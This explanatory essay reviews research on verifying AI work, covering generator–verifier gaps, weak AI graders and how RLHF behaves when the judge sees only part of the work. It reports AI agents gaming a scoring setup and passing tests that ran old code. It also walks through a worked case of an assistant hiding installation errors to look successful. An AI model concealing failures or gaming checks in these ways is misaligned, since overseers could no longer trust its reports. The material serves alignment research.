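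Wen, Leike and colleagues found that they needed far less time to understand and verify their agents' solutions to a research problem than they would have needed to propose them. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and closed 97% of the performance gap between that and training on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23%. But nobody on the team had predicted how the agents would game the scoring, and one of the best methods gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model. The researchers expect that agents trained only on outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

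Agents' scores have held up better on other problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents worked towards public benchmarks, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also appeared on a held-out benchmark, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they could test fixes on an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgement.

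## Whether the answer depends on how easily the work can be checked

Leike's optimism was based on the claim that checking work is usually easier than doing it, though he listed exceptions. A third view, which builds on those exceptions, is that nobody can say in general whether predicting approval is easier than doing the task well, because the answer depends on how much effort the work takes, how much effort checking it takes, and how many wrong outputs the check lets through.

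### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any user can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. A few are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

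Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
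4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

He reasons that a neural network learns most when it gets many updates that each carry a lot of information. As evidence, he notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he says it would be hard for a benchmark without those properties to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

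Developers can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Someone has to write the tests, but that effort is spread over every attempt the tests are used to check.

Speed, scale and graded rewards determine how much feedback a model gets, while only objective truth and low noise concern whether the feedback is right. Thumbs-up clicks arrive quickly from millions of users, and a developer can average them into a graded score, but they track quality only loosely. Wei assumes that AI can optimise virtually anything people can measure, including clicks. His law predicts competence when a check is fast and accurate, but when the check is fast and inaccurate, as with clicks, the same reasoning predicts a model that is very good at getting clicks.

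### Wentworth and Christiano on halting programs

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not easier than doing in general. His example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Similarly, multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes without being told what they are.

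Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, replied that this compares an easy case of doing a task with the hardest cases of checking one. If he wanted a program that halts and someone handed him one he couldn't understand, he would send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who wants a tall pile of sand doesn't need to decide whether a borderline pile counts as tall, because they can ask for a taller one.

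Christiano describes a judge who rejects whatever it can't confirm. This rule causes almost no difficulty when the task is to write a program that halts, because it is easy to write one that obviously does. A judge who applied the same rule to summaries of the 300-page report, without opening the report, would reject them all.

Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases doesn't protect a judge from someone looking for cases that it will wrongly find clear. He thought checking gets hard when a claim covers every possible input, as "this program has no security hole" does. Christiano agreed that such problems are hard, and attributed the difficulty almost entirely to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while a defender has to look everywhere. But he thought checking still helps the defender. Finding a hole is hard, but confirming one that someone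 has pointed out is usually easy, so people can have one AI search another's work and then check what it reports. He asked for an example of a software flaw that stays hard to confirm even after someone has described it.

Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure computer programs. Another participant objected that confirming and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, which a judge of finished work needs to know.

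Much of the dispute depends on whether the worker is an adversary. Training on a judge's verdicts can produce something like an adversary even without any intent to deceive, because RL strengthens whatever passes and so searches for the judge's blind spots much as an attacker would. Christiano's remedy is to have one AI search for flaws in another's work, and whether it works in training depends on whether the first AI can find the flaws that the second has learned to leave in.

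### Five tasks

The table compares how long five tasks take to do and to check. The times are rough and assume a skilled person, except where a program does the checking.

| Task | Doing it | Checking a finished result | What a quick check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudoku | Minutes to hours | An instant, by program | Nothing, if the program also compares the grid with the printed clues |
| A formal proof | Days to years | Usually seconds to hours, by program | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
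| A software patch | Hours to days | Minutes to run the tests, but often as long as writing it to understand the code fully | Anything the tests don't exercise |
| A long report | Weeks | Nearly as long, since the checker needs the same sources | Omissions and invented facts |
| A research plan | Days to weeks | Months or years, since someone has to carry it out | Whether the idea works |

Even for a sudoku, the check has to be complete. A program that tests the rows, columns and boxes but not the clues would accept the same memorised grid for every puzzle, so a model trained against it could score perfectly without ever solving one. Formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, have a similar weakness. A model can give a flawless proof of a theorem whose wording makes it trivial, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

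How easy a code patch is to check depends on its tests and on what the reviewer is judging. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 for an async conversion, and the result passed its tests because they ran the old code. A reviewer can often judge a finished feature faster than they could have written it, but still not know whether the product needed it.

The report and the plan can also be checked quickly, in that an expert can read either in an afternoon and form an opinion. An expert judging the plan is predicting how the research would turn out, so a model that learns what experts find promising can satisfy them without knowing whether the idea works. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, but this comparison may understate the problem for the report, because the difference is greatest when the writer made the facts up.

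### How Song and colleagues define the gap

Researchers have tried to measure the generator–verifier gap by having language models both answer questions and check answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by how much a checker improves a model's answers by filtering them. Call the answering model G and the checker V, and write J(G) for the average quality of G's answers. The checker gives each answer a score, û_V, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping answers above a threshold and dropping the rest. The gap is

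gap(G, V) = J(G[w(û_V)]) − J(G),

where G[w(û_V)] stands for G's answers after that reweighting.

In one illustration, a model answers a question about a babysitter's pay five times and gets it right three times, or 60%. A checker accepts three of the answers, two of which are right, so accuracy among accepted answers is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points over the original 60%. Filtering helped even though the checker judged only three of the five answers correctly, making it no more accurate at checking than the model was at solving.

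The notation used earlier shows why. For one problem, with competence C, acceptance rates a for right answers and f for wrong ones, and approval rate A, the gap works out as

C(1 − C)(a − f)/A.

The gap is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but it shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfection, because there are few wrong answers left to filter out. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In the babysitting example, the improvement is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%.

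One study sampled 128 answers per question to school and competition mathematics problems from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, then measured how much accuracy changed when a model filtered the answers. The change depended heavily on which model did the checking and which had written the answers. When the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, a Chinese model family, checked the half-billion-parameter version's answers to grade-school problems, accuracy among the answers it kept rose by 24.9 points. It rose by only 2.4 points when the large model checked its own answers, and fell by 4.1 points when the small model checked the large one's. When models repeatedly retrained on their own filtered answers, the gain from filtering disappeared within a few rounds.

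### Where checking beat solving

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checking on olympiad mathematics, mostly proofs with no short answer to look up. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems. Mathematical experts marked the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that the researchers kept, and judged 58% of the steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. Gemini needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution, whereas the experts took about two and a half hours to mark each one, or over 500 hours in total, even though they had the official solutions.

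Pandit and colleagues then had each of the three models check its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly, and the researchers concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving. This comparison favours checking, because a checker that calls every step correct without reading it will agree with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct. Its checking score will therefore equal the solving score, and it needs only a little skill at spotting errors to do better.

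Pandit and colleagues' main results use a stricter measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. A model that calls every step correct scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, scored 54.3%. The researchers also report the harmonic mean of the two shares. Together, the two figures imply that GPT-5 caught about 79% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and Llama about 10%, while all three accepted at least 94% of the right ones. Checkers err by approving too much, and the weakest solvers tend to approve nearly everything.

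Pandit and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reason at length raised its harmonic mean from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller version made almost no difference, as one would expect if the verdicts shared the same mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report gains from repeated checking on longer tasks in coding, robotics and medicine, but they also used finer scores and split the criteria into parts.

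For *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This is nearly the same as Song's gap. Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems gave larger gains than questions about common sense, social science and natural science. Their explanation is that checking a remembered fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it, while a sudoku grid can be checked without knowing how it was solved.

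Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, was one of the low-gain tasks. Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that checking a product offers no shortcut, but there is one. A checker can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far fewer steps than redoing a large multiplication and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so ten repetitions miss fewer than one in 1,000. Even a fast, reliable check like this helps only if the judge uses it, and the language models evidently got little benefit from it.

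Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on statements of 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to confirm or reject a proposed answer before it learned to supply the answer itself. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to supply the answers, but their ability to check them faded more slowly. Checking was less reliable than answering after the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the new and the old one when someone proposed them.

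They found a similar pattern with real facts. Asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model backs only Alice in about 70% of cases and only Bob in about 2%. In the rest it accepts both or neither. The accuracy rates for answering and checking aren't directly comparable, since random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right but almost never a basketball score. Still, the model clearly has knowledge that it can use to judge an answer but can't always use to give one.

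*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal state identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model never produces that answer in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, report that leading models store nearly all the facts tested but struggle to recall many of them. A model can therefore know which answer would be accepted and still fail to produce it, even when that answer is a single name.

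### Where checking was harder

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the opposite result. Across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, language models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria improved their accuracy.

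Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test in which a model couldn't check a solution just by working out the answer. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right final answer. In each, they removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, left out a premise, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. A model graded each solution from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted its verdict as right if it gave a flawed solution less than full marks.

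Nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. On the damaged solutions, OpenAI's o1 gave the right verdict only 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the most accurate, 83.4%. The models also wrote more text when checking these solutions than when solving the problems.

In one case, a solution to an arithmetic problem about toy cars and trucks asserted the answer by citing an invented "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

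In a test with easier problems of the same kind, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions. They took less time to grade than to solve. They were no better than chance at noticing a missing step, so their advantage did not extend to every kind of error, but they relied far less on the final answer.

Sun and colleagues concluded that models judging a solution often work out the answer themselves and approve the solution if it reaches the same answer. They tested this in four open models by replacing the internal activity produced by a right final answer with the activity a wrong one would produce. This changed the verdict in a substantial share of cases, even though the written reasoning was the same. Training had mostly rewarded these models for reaching right answers, so it did little to teach them to judge the steps in between.

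### Better models make mistakes that are harder to see

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to write and to check answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers accepted right answers readily, especially on easy problems. How well they rejected wrong answers depended on which model had written them. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

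Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The models had not been trained against these checkers, so the stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch only because those models were better at the task.

The false-pass rate f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Suppose the weaker model gets 40% of its answers right and the stronger one 80%. The judge then wrongly accepts 19% of all the weaker model's answers and 17% of the stronger model's. The stronger model makes a third as many mistakes, but the judge accepts almost as many wrong answers from it.

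The stronger model is still more competent, and most of the approval it gets is for right answers. But the argument that judges who rarely err will teach the task depends on f staying low as models improve, and in these results f stays low only if the judge improves too.

Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases in which a checker rejected a right answer involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A judge that checks this way is doing the task, so checking can't take much less work than doing it.

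### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The checker is right 85% of the time, so it is worse at checking than the model is at solving. But about 98% of the answers it accepts are right, so keeping only those raises accuracy by eight points. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* would count this as a case where checking is harder, while Song and colleagues would count it as a positive gap.

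Sun and colleagues also use different standards for solvers and checkers, marking a solver on its final answer and a checker on whether it noticed bad reasoning. Hard2Verify marks every step of a solver's work, and the same sort of model does much worse at solving by that standard. Claude Sonnet 4 got only four of its 72 olympiad solutions entirely right. It is unclear how far the two results conflict, because Hard2Verify's marking was stricter and its problems were much harder.

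The value of a separate check also depends on which models do the solving and checking. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect that a separate check adds little for the newer reasoning models because these have already checked their answers while solving. Checkers were also more likely to accept wrong answers when the solver's answers resembled their own, and checkers from a different model family than the solver did best.

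These findings partly support the third view. Checking helps more on logic puzzles than on factual questions. But on a single set of grade-school problems, Song and colleagues measured effects ranging from a 25-point gain to a four-point loss, depending on the pair of models. How easily work can be checked depends on the judge and the worker as well as the task, so we can't predict from the type of task alone whether approval will be easy to win.

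### A theorem about recognising and producing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved a link between the two abilities in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They consider a model that has learned from true statements and now produces statements of its own. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, and write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. From the model they build a test, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They apply the test to a mixture that is half training statements and half errors picked at random. If the test is wrong on a share *r* of this mixture, the share of errors among the statements that the model itself produces is at least

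2r − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the test accepts and their share of the training data. It is small for a well-calibrated model.

A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the test misjudges 20% of the mixture, then at least 39.7% minus δ of the birthdays the model produces are wrong.

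The proof considers the two ways the test can fail. If the test accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 10% of all errors, the model produces those errors more than 10% of the time. If the test rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. If those statements had more weight than that in the training data, the excess must have gone to errors, apart from the discrepancy δ. Adding the error probabilities from the two cases gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because the failure rate on each half of the mixture has a weight of only 1/2 in r.

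The theorem implies that a model that rarely produces errors can also recognise them, if someone reads off its probabilities in this way. It doesn't imply the reverse, since a model whose test never fails could still produce errors. It also doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' findings. They asked the models for a verdict instead of reading their probabilities, and they planted flaws in otherwise convincing solutions. Kalai and colleagues used random errors, most of which are easy to spot.

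### Checking against the truth and predicting a judge

The theorem and all these measurements score a checker against the truth, which comes from an answer key or from experts, and not against the verdicts of a fallible judge. In an earlier example, a model got 40% of its outputs right, and a judge accepted 95% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. Someone who always knew which outputs were right would predict that judge's verdict correctly 68% of the time. Someone who always predicted "accept" without reading anything would do equally well, so perfect checking gives no advantage in predicting this judge.

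The results of Sun and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two skills with o1 as the judge. Suppose there is an equal mix of sound solutions, damaged solutions with right answers, and solutions with wrong answers. A perfect judge of reasoning would expect o1 to give full marks only to the sound solutions, while a cruder predictor would expect full marks for any solution with the right final answer. Because o1 gave full marks to about 75% of the damaged solutions, the cruder predictor is right about its verdicts at least 87% of the time, compared with at least 71% for the perfect judge of reasoning.

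Applying the crude rule is much easier than carefully reading every step, which supports the view that predicting a verdict is easier than checking quality. But a model can't apply the rule without knowing the right answer, so on these problems the easiest good way to predict o1's verdict still requires solving the problem.

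## What a judge who sees only part of the work ends up rewarding

When o1 gave full marks to a solution with a missing step, it had the whole solution to read, but many judges see less. The reader of the 500-word summary never opens the report, and someone who asks an AI assistant to install a program may see only the messages that the installation prints. *Partial observability* means that the judge sees only some of the facts that determine how good the work is. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model under this condition. They assume a judge who wants the right things and reasons consistently, so whatever goes wrong comes from the judge's limited view and the beliefs the judge uses to fill the gaps.

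### Two scores for the same behaviour

The theory uses these terms:

- A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment, including what the judge can't see. A *trajectory*, s, is the sequence of states from the start of a task to its end.
- An *observation*, o(s), is what the judge sees of a trajectory, such as the lines of a log file.
- The judge's *belief*, B(s′ | o), is the probability that the judge gives to trajectory s′ after seeing o.
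- A *policy*, π, is the model's rule for choosing what to do in each state. Unlike the judge, the model sees the full state.

Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is by the judge's own standards. The true return G(s) is the total reward along a trajectory. The judge can't see the trajectory, so it scores what it sees by averaging over everything that might have happened, weighted by its belief:

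G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′.

If a job is worth 10 points when it succeeds and −2 when it fails, a judge who is 75% sure from the log that it succeeded will value the work at 7 points, whichever happened. A policy's true value, J(π), is the average of the actual scores over the trajectories it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs(π), is the average of the judge's estimates over the same trajectories.

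Training on the judge's comparisons maximises apparent value. The judge prefers trajectory s₁ to s₂ with probability σ(β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))), where σ is the same function as in the reward model and β sets how reliably the judge picks the trajectory that looks better. Standard reward modelling assumes the judge saw everything, so it treats differences in apparent return as differences in true return. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model recovers G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, and RL then finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

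The derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning a given trajectory always looks the same to the judge. It also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation assumes that the judge averages over possible histories, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous and expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad.

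### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge with a limited view can overestimate or underestimate the quality of the work. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error E⁻(s) is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors for a policy π.

A model can therefore look better by increasing the judge's overestimates or reducing the judge's underestimates. Emmons, one of the researchers, gave Filan an example of each from his childhood, when his parents wanted the house cleaned and he wanted to go out and play. He could sweep the debris under the couch, or he could carry the broom through the living room on every trip, even when it was out of his way, so they would see him working. That route took longer and blocked his parents' view of the television.

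The formal definitions compare a policy with π*, the policy that is best by true value:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its overestimation error and its apparent value are higher than those of π*.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if both its underestimation error and its true value are lower than those of π*.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. If a policy π_obs has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and π* does not have the highest apparent value, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

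The proof is short. On any trajectory at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. Writing out both sides and rearranging gives

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

The judge must overestimate π_obs more than π*, underestimate it less than π*, or both. The first, together with π_obs's higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. The second, together with its lower J, is overjustification.

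A judge can rate a worse policy above a better one only if the judge's errors favour the worse one more. The theorem still allows training with a limited view to find the best policy, since the judge may also rate that policy highest.

The two names also suggest more than the definitions require. Consider four options, adapted from an example by Lang and colleagues. The judge can't tell a from b or c from d, and finds the members of each pair equally likely. The true values of a, b, c and d are 4, −20, 3 and 2, and d occasionally turns into b. Option a looks worth −8 and c looks worth 2.5, so training picks c. This counts as overjustification, although the model has justified nothing and c is better than it looks. The model only avoided a, a good option that the judge could mistake for a terrible one.

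In another of their examples, some tasks start badly through no fault of the model, and the model learns to skip a useful step because that step would reveal the bad start.

It also matters that the standard is π*, the policy that does the task best. Emmons told Filan that a model that does nothing leaves you not knowing the name on page 79 of the phone book, while one that read the book aloud would not, yet doing nothing is hardly deceptive. Measuring against π* avoids this problem. The researchers considered letting people choose any reference policy, but decided that the choice could change the meaning of the definitions too much. Emmons also believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy.

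### Concealing a failed installation

Lang and colleagues apply the theory to an assistant that installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The judge reads only the log. When the assistant installs CUDA, it can add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and a failure whose error message the assistant discarded loses 5 + r, where r is how much the judge dislikes concealment. If the log shows only the driver installation, the judge believes with probability h, its suspicion, that the assistant hid a failure, and with probability 1 − h that the assistant never tried to install CUDA.

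| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Assistant stopped without trying | Nothing | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |

The last two rows look the same to the judge, so both have an apparent return of (1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r), which simplifies to 1 − h(5 + r).

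Reporting and concealing lead to different results only when the installation fails. A reported failure looks worth −4 and a concealed one looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Concealment therefore looks better whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, that is, whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

The chance of success doesn't affect how sure the judge must be that silence means a hidden failure before training favours reporting. The judge must be more than 83% sure if r = 1, more than 50% sure if r = 5, and more than 20% sure if r = 20. If r = 0, concealment looks better to any judge who isn't certain, but it then does no harm by the judge's own standards.

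Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r = 1 and h = 0.5. Reporting has a true value of 3.5 and looks worth 3.5. Concealing has a true value of 3 and looks worth 4.5. The assistant installs CUDA equally often either way, so the whole gain in approval comes from making its failures look better. This is deceptive inflation, and the judge overestimates the value of concealing by 1.5 points on average.

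Making the judge more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the expected loss from trying is larger than the expected gain, so the best plan is to install the drivers and stop. But stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying with errors discarded produces either the same log or a visible success. Unless success is impossible, trying with errors discarded therefore looks better on average than stopping, however suspicious the judge is.

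Suppose the chance of success is 10%, r = 1 and h = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 point, but a wary judge mistakes it for a cover-up and values it at −4.4. The judge correctly values installing with normal reporting at −2.5, and values concealment at about −2.9. Training therefore favors installing with normal reporting, even though the attempt isn't worth making. This behavior is called overjustification. A trusting judge would instead teach the model to hide failures.

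### Paying to prove that the work is done

A more familiar example of overjustification is an assistant installing Python and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. The assistant can turn on a verbose setting, but that prints a long log that the judge doesn't want to read.

A quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success is worth 5 − r, and a failure, which always shows in the log, is worth −1. The assistant can also skip NumPy. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the judge believes with probability t (the judge's trust) that the assistant installed it quietly, and otherwise that the assistant never tried.

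Let p be the chance that the installation succeeds. Counting from the point at which Python is in place, skipping NumPy looks worth 5t, and a verbose installation looks worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p). Skipping looks better than the verbose installation when

t > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the switch comes at t = 0.3.

| Plan | True value | Apparent value, t = 0.9 | Apparent value, t = 0.1 |
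|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The quiet installation is actually the best plan, but it doesn't win in either column and wouldn't at any other level of trust. Skipping always produces silence. The quiet installation produces silence when it works and an error when it fails, so it looks worse than skipping by (1 − p)(5t + 1), which is positive whenever failure is possible.

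Lang and colleagues give a small example with the same structure, in which the judge can't fix the problem by changing its preferences among the things it sees. Standard training favours actions that always produce silence if the judge prefers silence to errors, and actions that always produce errors if it prefers errors. No pattern of verdicts makes it favour the useful action, which usually ends in silence and sometimes in an error.

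The two failures have opposite implications for whether approval is easier to win than the task is to do. A model that skips NumPy wins approval with less work than the task requires. With a distrustful judge, the model has to do the whole task and also produce evidence that it did, so winning approval takes more work than the task alone. Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a virtue they really have. Emmons pointed out that here the human bears the loss, since the model's only reward is the human's good opinion. Filan also thought the extra reporting could be welcome to a developer who worries that an AI is doing something wrong and wants to build a better one.

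Lang and colleagues checked where the formula predicts behaviour will switch by running RLHF with a simulated judge over a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the learned behaviour matched the formula except in four settings, where the model chose the verbose log and the formula predicted skipping.

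### A judge who knows the policy

So far, the judge's beliefs have not depended on the model's policy. Lang and colleagues also consider a judge who knows the model's exact policy and how the environment works, and who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. For this judge, J_obs = J, so training favours the truly best policy even if the judge sees very little.

This is because an ideal reasoner's estimates average out to what it expected before looking. Some observations will make the judge too optimistic about a trajectory and others too pessimistic, but the errors cancel over everything the policy might do. The judge's initial expectation was the policy's true value, which it could calculate without any log.

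In the NumPy example, this judge would interpret silence differently under each policy. If the model always skips the installation, silence means NumPy isn't installed, and the judge would value the policy at 0. If the model always installs NumPy quietly, silence means the installation succeeded, and the judge would value the policy at 2. Verbose installation would get 1.5, so the judge would correctly rank quiet installation first.

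Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The policy changes with every training update, and nobody can yet work out a large neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers. A judge who grew more suspicious only after catching some concealment might still push the model back to reporting failures once h passed 5/(5 + r). With concealment rare again, the judge would have less reason to stay suspicious. The theorems don't cover this cycle because they hold the judge's belief fixed.

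### Teaching the learner what the judge can't see

Standard RLHF assumes a judge who sees everything, which is part of the problem. A developer could instead give the learning system a description of what the judge sees and then believes. The system could then search for values that would have led this judge to these verdicts. Even if the description is perfect, several sets of values may fit the verdicts.

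Theorem 5.2 describes all of them. Let B be the table of the judge's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards of states to give the returns of trajectories. A return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ. This condition means that G′ comes from some assignment of rewards to states and averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. More data can't reduce it, since a judge with either set of values would give the same verdicts.

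In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the judge's verdicts determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the judge, on seeing a success, thinks there is a 20% chance that error messages were off. Adding 40 points to success with messages off and taking 10 points from ordinary success changes the average by 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. A learner could therefore conclude that the judge values success with messages off at 50 and ordinary success at 0, instead of 10 each, and teach the model to switch off error messages every time.

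The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The learner can work out the penalty for a failure by comparing an empty log with a log that contains only a failure. It can then use that penalty to work out what Python alone is worth from a log where Python succeeds and NumPy fails. Suppose a silent log then looks worth 4.5 points more than Python alone. If the learner knows the judge's trust is 0.9, it can infer that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points.

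Lang and colleagues compared standard training with training that took the judge's view into account, using a simulated judge and setting r = 1.

| Example and setting | Truly best plan | Standard training | Training that models the judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, suspicion 0.5 | Install and report | Install and conceal | Install and conceal |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | Install and report | Stop after the drivers |
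| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.9 | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Install quietly | Install with the verbose log | Install quietly |

Modelling the judge's view restored the best plan in both NumPy settings and one of the two CUDA settings. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one correct result there to luck, so the theory accounts for only the two NumPy successes. They also give an example in which some of the values that fit the verdicts lead to worse behaviour than simply maximising apparent value. Modelling the judge can therefore backfire if the learner settles on the wrong values.

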